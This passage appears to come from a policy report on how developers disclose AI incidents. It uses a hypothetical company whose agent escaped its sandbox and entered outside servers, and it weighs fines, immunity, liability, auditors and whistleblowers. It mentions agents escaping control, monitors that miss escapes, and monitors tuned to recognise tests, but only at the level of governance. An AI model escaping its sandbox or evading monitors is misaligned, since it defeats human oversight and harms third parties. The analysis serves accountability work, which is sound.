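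According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication. A limited delay is reasonable for a flaw that others could exploit. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw, then publish their findings even if the company hasn't repaired it. Without a deadline, a developer could postpone publication by leaving the repair unfinished.

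Before signing an agreement with Larkfield, a reviewer should check that it:

- defines confidential information narrowly, and excludes facts that are merely damaging;
- sets a deadline for comments and redactions, after which the reviewer may publish;
- lets the reviewer state that a redaction exists and whether it affects the conclusion;
- sends disputes to someone other than the managers under review;
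- leaves the reviewer free to report a danger or a breach of law to the authorities.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around the developer's specific safety claims and reporting the results publicly. Testing specific claims also makes it easier to publish results while keeping sensitive details secret. If Larkfield claims that its monitor catches 95% of escapes, a reviewer can publish that it caught 70% without revealing how the other 30% got past it.

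### When governments keep their findings secret

Governments withhold information too, and they can be harder to challenge because the public often has no other source. Australia has not published the findings behind its 18 recommendations on the Medicare incident. According to Bot Mutiny, the ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", while the prime minister described the privacy harm as minor. Both statements may be right, but without the findings, readers can't check them against the timeline or learn whether the government's own systems should have caught the agent.

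Services Australia, whose portal the agent entered, helped carry out the review. Involving its staff made sense because they knew the system best, but the agency's role in reviewing its own portal is also a reason to publish the findings. The government could probably have left out the technical weaknesses and still explained who learned of the incident, when, and what they did next. Other governments with similar portals could have used that account.

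The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for the federal government. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre has no permanent leader, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

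CAISSI might be silent because it is short of staff, because its results contain security-sensitive details, or because officials don't want to embarrass a company. Each reason would call for a different response, and outsiders can't tell which applies. They also can't compare the government's results with what a developer says about its own model. Publishing the date of each test, the model's name and a one-paragraph conclusion would reveal few secrets and resolve much of this uncertainty.

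### Who should receive what about Larkfield's March incident

Suppose Larkfield has to disclose the March incident properly, along with the February event that its investigators missed. The table assumes a regulator that can demand documents, as the European Commission can. "Affected companies" means the owners of the outside servers and the operator of the software mirror. The timings are suggestions, and any legal deadline takes precedence.

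| Information | Regulator | Affected companies | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | First notice at once; file on request | As soon as Larkfield identifies them | Within days, once Larkfield understands the technique | Short notice within weeks; full account after the repair, or within 90 days |
| Timeline | Complete, for both events | Everything the agent did on their systems | Outline without names | Dates of occurrence, detection and notification |
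| Network addresses, accounts and tokens | All | Those that concern their systems | Only what helps them spot the same activity | None |
| The fault in the mirror | Full description | Full description for the operator; protective steps for the server owners | Enough to check their own mirrors | Type of fault, after the repair |
| Logs and reasoning traces | Complete, with personal data masked where possible | Extracts about their systems | Short extracts that show the warning signs | Selected extracts, with any cuts marked |
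| Personal data | Only what an investigation needs | Data about their own customers or staff | None | Number of people affected |
| Staff interviews | A summary of what staff knew and when | None | Lessons, without names | Lessons, without names |
| Reporting decision | Facts and reasons, without the legal advice | Why the notice took 11 days | None | Severity score and the reason for the delay |
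| Cause and correction | Full analysis and test results | Whether the agent could return | Which controls failed and which worked | Summary, and whether an outsider tested the repair |

Larkfield should tell the other developers before the repair is finished, because they may use the same mirror. It can explain how to check their settings without disclosing how it trains its model. The public account should name an affected company only if that company agrees or its customers need to protect themselves. Larkfield should also give the reviewer every version, so the reviewer can check that the shorter ones leave out detail without misrepresenting the incident.

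## Penalties, protections and other incentives for developers

Larkfield will disclose the March incident this fully only if doing so seems better than keeping quiet. Lawmakers and reviewers can influence that choice, though not always as they intend.

### When reporting pays

Suppose Larkfield cares only about money and knows of an incident that no outsider has noticed. It will report the incident if:

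cost of reporting < chance of being found out × extra cost of being caught

The cost of reporting includes staff time, lost customers, lawsuits and any penalty for the incident itself. The extra cost of being caught is everything Larkfield would lose if the incident came out later instead of staying hidden for good. The table uses invented figures in millions of dollars. At the starting point, the $10 million cost of being caught includes a $1 million fine.

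| Situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of being found out | Extra cost of being caught | Expected cost of silence | Does Larkfield report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | No |
| The fine rises to $3 million | 3 | 20% | 12 | 2.4 | No |
| The fine rises to $10 million | 3 | 20% | 19 | 3.8 | Yes |
| The chance of detection doubles | 3 | 40% | 10 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Protection halves the cost of reporting | 1.5 | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | Yes |
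| Authorities waive the fine for everyone | 3 | 20% | 9 | 1.8 | No |

With these figures, Larkfield would report only if the fine exceeded $6 million. The maximum fines in California ($1 million) and New York ($3 million) are too low, but the EU's is high enough. It is 3% of turnover, so a developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million. Developers will expect to pay less than these maximums, though, because regulators often impose much smaller fines.

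The chance of detection depends partly on the reviewer. In the earlier sampling example, each minor incident file had a 7.5% chance of selection. If selection were the only way anyone could find out about a minor incident, Larkfield would report it only if being caught cost more than $40 million extra. The reviewer read every severe file, so for severe incidents an extra cost above $3 million would be enough, provided Larkfield had opened a file and scored the incident honestly.

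Protecting companies that report incidents helps only if companies that stay silent don't get the same protection, as the last row of the table shows. But if Larkfield could escape every penalty by reporting, it would have less reason to prevent incidents. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) proposes a compromise in which those who report their own violations pay slightly less than the fine they could expect if they stayed silent. If the full fine were $10 million and the chance of detection 20%, a company that reported would pay just under $2 million. It would gain slightly by reporting, but the incident would still cost it almost as much as the expected fine.

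Companies seem to respond to both threats and protection. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

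In the model, Larkfield is a single decision-maker, but the people who work there have different concerns. The duty engineer may worry about being blamed, the lawyers about lawsuits and the head of sales about a contract. A fine on the company might not change what the engineer writes in the triage note.

### Limited immunity for pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never got the warning.

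The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme with limited immunity, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead since 1976. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details from each report and send the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement. This promise does not cover reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities.

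If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

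The FAA can still put the violation on the person's record. NASA has received more than two million reports, but this total does not show how many people would have filed without the immunity.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law giving immunity to air traffic controllers who promptly reported their mistakes. According to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg's 2003 account, the air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose much less, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the extra reports therefore concerned less serious events, but controllers seem to have left some serious ones unreported before the law too. The law came with a campaign to encourage reporting, so immunity may not explain the whole increase.

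Larkfield's engineers have no licence to lose, so the FAA's separate scheme for airlines may be a better model for the company. An airline can normally avoid a fine if it discloses a violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it at once and agrees on a lasting correction. Under similar conditions, Larkfield could get relief for the February event, which its staff had missed, but not if an executive had deliberately lowered the severity score to avoid a report. The pilots' scheme excludes accidents, and an AI scheme with the same exclusion would offer no protection for the most harmful incidents. Excluding them may be right for penalties, but regulators would then need another way to get frank accounts of those incidents.

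### Why incidents go unreported

Fear of punishment is only one reason that incidents go unreported. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, compared patients' records with hospitals' incident reports and found that staff had not reported 86% of the events that harmed patients. Staff had not considered roughly six in ten of all the harmful events reportable. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

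Immunity would have done little to get the events that nobody recognised reported. Larkfield's duty engineer could likewise dismiss the March event as a configuration fault in good faith. Clear examples of what counts as an incident, and a rule that staff flag doubtful cases, would probably help more than a promise not to punish anyone.

Employers also leave many workplace injuries out of their records. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006) matched the official US survey of workplace injuries, which relies on these records, with other records in Michigan. They used capture-recapture, the method described earlier for estimating how many incidents are on no list, and concluded that the survey missed up to 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses.

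A company's attitude to safety also seems to affect how fully it reports injuries. Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti (2008) compared the injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the same site. Contractors whose workers described a poor attitude to safety had left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for those whose workers described a good one. The study does not prove that the attitude caused the difference. But even the better contractors left out almost half of eligible injuries, so a reviewer should not assume that a conscientious developer's list is complete.

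### What GovAI's researchers recommend

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, have addressed AI incident reporting in several papers. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, surveyed 51 experts on 50 possible practices for leading AI developers. One was to report accidents and near-misses to the appropriate government bodies and to other developers. On average, the experts agreed with all 50. However, each practice was described in a single sentence, which is easy to agree with, and the result doesn't settle who should receive the reports or what the recipients could do with them.

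*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Noam Kolt, GovAI's Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposes that developers share safety-critical information with government, other developers and independent experts, giving each group only what is suitable for it. The disclosure plan for Larkfield's March incident follows the same principle.

Lennart Heim, a co-author of that paper who formerly worked at GovAI, later examined nine safety-critical industries with Kevin Wei. They distinguish reporting systems meant for learning from those meant to hold companies accountable. They found that systems with both goals are rare because the goals call for opposite designs. Fear of fines will discourage companies from sending voluntary reports directly to a regulator that can fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and accountability.

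Another suggestion is to collect reports from more kinds of people. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, with separate ones for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and other groups. The main public databases of AI incidents, by contrast, depend on volunteers, and most of the top contributors to one of the best-known databases come from civil society. Volunteers often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, because usually only the developer has it.

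In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent board to investigate significant incidents. It cites American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

Under such a combination, the law would require Larkfield to report a serious escape to a regulator, while an engineer who noticed a near-miss could write in confidence to a body with no power to punish. The reviewer would see the mandatory reports and perhaps anonymised lessons from the confidential ones. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, though, because there are so few frontier developers.

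### The liability relief of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force discussed incident reporting at a White House meeting. Accounts differ on whom it wanted to protect. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported that an unnamed official had told Bloomberg that the Force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months or longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, gives the same account and calls the change a reversal. A month earlier, the Force had threatened developers with unspecified consequences if they failed to report.

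The White House task force's statement is about companies that come under attack. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action when AI overwhelms a company's defences, and quotes its reference to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". The administration's account of the meeting, carried by CNA, also describes options for letting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. That account covers the standards for AI developers' incident reports separately.

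The official wording therefore supports relief for victims of AI-driven attacks. It is unclear whether the Force also meant to protect developers whose own models cause incidents, since the only source for that is the unnamed official. A developer could qualify under either reading if it were the victim, as Larkfield would be if somebody's agents stole its weights. In March, however, Larkfield's own agent was the intruder, so Larkfield could qualify only under the broader reading.

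Even the broader version would not give Larkfield a legal right to protection. The Force encouraged federal agencies to hold back, but this does not bind California's attorney general or the company whose server the agent entered. A reviewer should not record Larkfield as protected without a written commitment from a particular agency. The relief Geller describes also seems to depend on what defences a company had, not on whether it reported the attack. If agencies also waived penalties for companies that did not report, the waiver would give companies no reason to report.

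### Protection for timely reports in Australia

Australia is planning stronger penalties, along with some protection for companies that report on time, according to Head Topics. The government has not yet said how much protection it will offer or on what conditions.

It must also decide how this protection fits with the proposed offence of failing to prevent a model's harmful conduct. If a timely report gave no protection against prosecution for that offence, Larkfield's lawyers might advise against writing a frank one. But complete protection could let a reckless developer escape prosecution by filing quickly.

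One option is to make protection depend on what the company did before the incident. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, proposes this for software companies in the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026). A company would be liable for a bad outcome only if it had failed to take basic precautions, such as using the current secure version of an open-source package. For Larkfield, the precautions might include a tested monitor, a closed sandbox and logs that nobody can alter. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, thinks such a scheme may be hard to carry out because the threats keep changing. An authority would have to update the list of precautions often, or developers could get protection for ones that no longer worked.

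### Pressures on those who sign off

Competition can make a bad release profitable. Suppose another month of testing would reduce the chance that Larkfield's new model causes a serious failure from 2% to 1%. A failure would cost Larkfield $1 billion and other people $9 billion, while the delay would cost Larkfield $50 million in sales lost to rivals. Larkfield would release the model now, because the extra testing would save it only an expected $10 million. But the testing would save Larkfield and everyone else a combined $100 million in expectation, enough to justify the delay. If its rivals had to wait too, the month might cost Larkfield only $8 million, and it would choose to test.

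Share offerings create incentives both for and against openness. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that Anthropic recently went public. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid bad news and launch products on time. But US law lets investors sue over materially misleading statements in the offering documents, and the defendants can include the directors and the executives who signed. If Larkfield told investors that its sandboxes had never failed, the March file could become evidence against those directors and executives.

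Listed companies must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers threats to the company's own systems and information, so it might not apply if an agent damaged only somebody else's. A small escape might be immaterial to investors even if it revealed a serious fault in the monitor.

#### Personal accountability

California's fines apply to the company, not to the leaders who approve a release. British financial regulators can also penalise senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and the problems that followed left many of them unable to use their accounts. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 in 2023. Among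 other criticisms, it said he had not made sure TSB had enough assurance that its main supplier was ready for the launch.

A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes draft guidance that will help British supervisors decide whether managers took reasonable steps against cyberattacks. The guidance would explain existing duties without adding new rules. Similar guidance for AI would give the two Larkfield panel members who opened only the summary a personal reason to read the rest.

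Signatories might protect themselves instead of the public, by demanding hundreds of pages so they can say they considered everything, or by no longer putting their doubts in writing. A reasonable-steps test limits this problem because a signatory who considered the evidence carefully but turned out to be wrong should have a defence.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees can greatly increase the chance of detection because they see things that no outsider can. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they reasonably believe the developer has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously and give monthly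 updates to the person who raised the concern.

Larkfield's duty engineer would probably qualify for protection. A salesperson who knew that a customer had been promised live access might not, although general California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation. An engineer who reported a dangerous practice that was neither illegal nor potentially catastrophic might not be protected by either law. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

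Employees who report wrongdoing can still suffer for it despite legal protection. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often receive a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. This suggests that rewards encourage reporting, though the industries differ in other ways. A reward based on money recovered would rarely encourage employees to report an AI near-miss, because there is usually no money to recover.

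### Liability and insurance

The Trump administration has relied mainly on the threat of lawsuits to make developers careful. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. Developers who must pay for the harm their models cause have a reason to prevent it, and officials don't need to understand the technology first.

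People harmed by hacking that an AI agent carries out may not be able to win in court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, explains that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Courts have also not settled how to divide the blame between the company that built a model and the business that used it. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care.

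Stronger liability would make Larkfield more careful, but could also make it more secretive. Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. If Larkfield were worth $20 billion and its model caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 2% of the damage. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes two alternatives to assigning blame. Governments could grant immunity, which in principle encourages companies to be open about their practices, or a fund could compensate victims without proof of fault. A fund would help the owner of the outside server sooner, but it would give Larkfield little reason to improve its sandbox unless developers' contributions depended on their risk.

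Insurers could in theory give developers some of the missing incentive to take precautions. An insurer might inspect Larkfield's monitors before covering it and charge less if the monitors worked. But the insurer would need to know which precautions reduce losses, and there have been few insured AI losses to learn from. Some insurers may avoid the risk altogether. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies.

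Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 53, unlike the bill that California's governor vetoed a year earlier, does not focus on making companies liable for harm. Their earlier research with Daniel Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, shows why liability and insurance may work badly together. They interviewed more than 60 specialists and found that lawyers handling data breaches often discouraged investigators from writing full reports and kept findings from insurers, because claimants might obtain them. As a result, both the companies and their insurers lacked information they needed to prevent the next breach.

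### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if Larkfield can replace it next year. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes their experiment with 473 of these factories.

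Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and their factories went on to reduce pollution.

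The experiment tested these changes as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a safety case. But an AI scheme could copy most of the changes. Developers could pay into a common fund, a public body could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat some of the auditors' work. Random assignment would be difficult with only a handful of qualified organisations, but the public body could still choose among those without a conflict of interest.

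It would be better for the independent board committee to appoint the auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord, for a fixed term, than for the managers responsible for releases to appoint them. Reviewers can also depend on a company for more than payment. METR and Redwood, for example, worried about future invitations.

### Whether developers already have enough reason to be careful

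Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September 2026 that the industry did not need to slow down together. He cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The argument for this view is that a company that releases a dangerous product will lose customers, staff and investors, so companies will hold such products back without being told to.

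OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused work on its most capable models, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. No law required either company to do so.

But all these decisions came under intense scrutiny, so they don't show what developers would do without it. The incidents themselves, and the long delays before companies including Meta disclosed them, are evidence against Zuckerberg's view. Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked for binding rules or shared standards, which suggests that each company's own incentives aren't enough. They may have other motives, since rules that a rich company can afford might burden a smaller rival.

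The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to European regulators as well as the public. This is weak evidence that large potential fines make companies report incidents, because Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI made the connection, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it secret. An incident that only the developer knew about would be a better test, but outsiders can't count how many such incidents have gone unreported.

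Existing incentives are probably strongest for failures that customers would notice and weakest for hidden ones, such as the February event at Larkfield. An outside reviewer can do the most about hidden failures, because reviewing a sample of files creates some chance that the company will be caught, where before there was almost none.

### When rewards and penalties backfire

On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and Transocean visited Deepwater Horizon, Transocean's drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. That evening the well blew out, and 11 people died. The rig's injury record was a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

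Rewarding low incident counts also discourages reporting. Suppose Larkfield's agents cause 100 incidents in a year, and it detects and reports 80. A rival's agents cause 200, but it detects and reports only 40 because its monitors are poor. The rival would look twice as safe in the published totals, although its agents caused twice as many incidents. If customers or insurers used those totals, Larkfield would lose money by having better monitors. A bonus for staff who had no incidents would similarly discourage reporting inside the company.

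Rewarding high report counts would not solve the problem, because developers could file hundreds of trivial reports and hide the serious ones among them. A reviewer could instead measure how many of Larkfield's known incidents its own staff found before an outsider did, and how long the staff took to tell the people affected. The reviewer could also plant harmless test events and count how many Larkfield's monitors catch. Larkfield would find it harder to improve these results by hiding information, though it could still tune its monitors to recognise the tests.

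If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, developers can have an incentive not to look. A company that searched its old training runs and found ten escapes would have to consider filing ten reports, while one that never searched would have none to consider. Lawmakers could partly correct this by penalising developers for missing incidents that a reasonable search would have found, and by treating late discoveries leniently when they came from the developer's own search.

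When a developer promptly corrects an early report, the reviewer should treat the correction as a sign of good practice, not an admission of fault. Newspapers and politicians should take the same care when they criticize developers. If they treat a developer that discloses 30 incidents more harshly than one that discloses none, other developers will learn to disclose none.
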